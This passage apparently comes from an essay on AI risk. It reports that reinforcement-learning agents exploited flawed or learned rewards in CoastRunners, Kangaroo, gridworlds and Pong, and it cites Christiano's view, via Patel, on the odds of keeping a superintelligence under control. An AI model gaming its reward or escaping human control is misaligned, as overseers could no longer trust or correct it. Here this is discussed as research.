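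The experiments on Gym tasks support that part of the argument. Agents trained on a flawed reward have exploited it in CoastRunners, Kangaroo and the grids, and the agent in the Pong experiment exploited its learned reward in the same way. These experiments provide no evidence about the three years or a takeover, which depend on how capable AI systems become and how much control people give them.

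According to Patel, Christiano thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.
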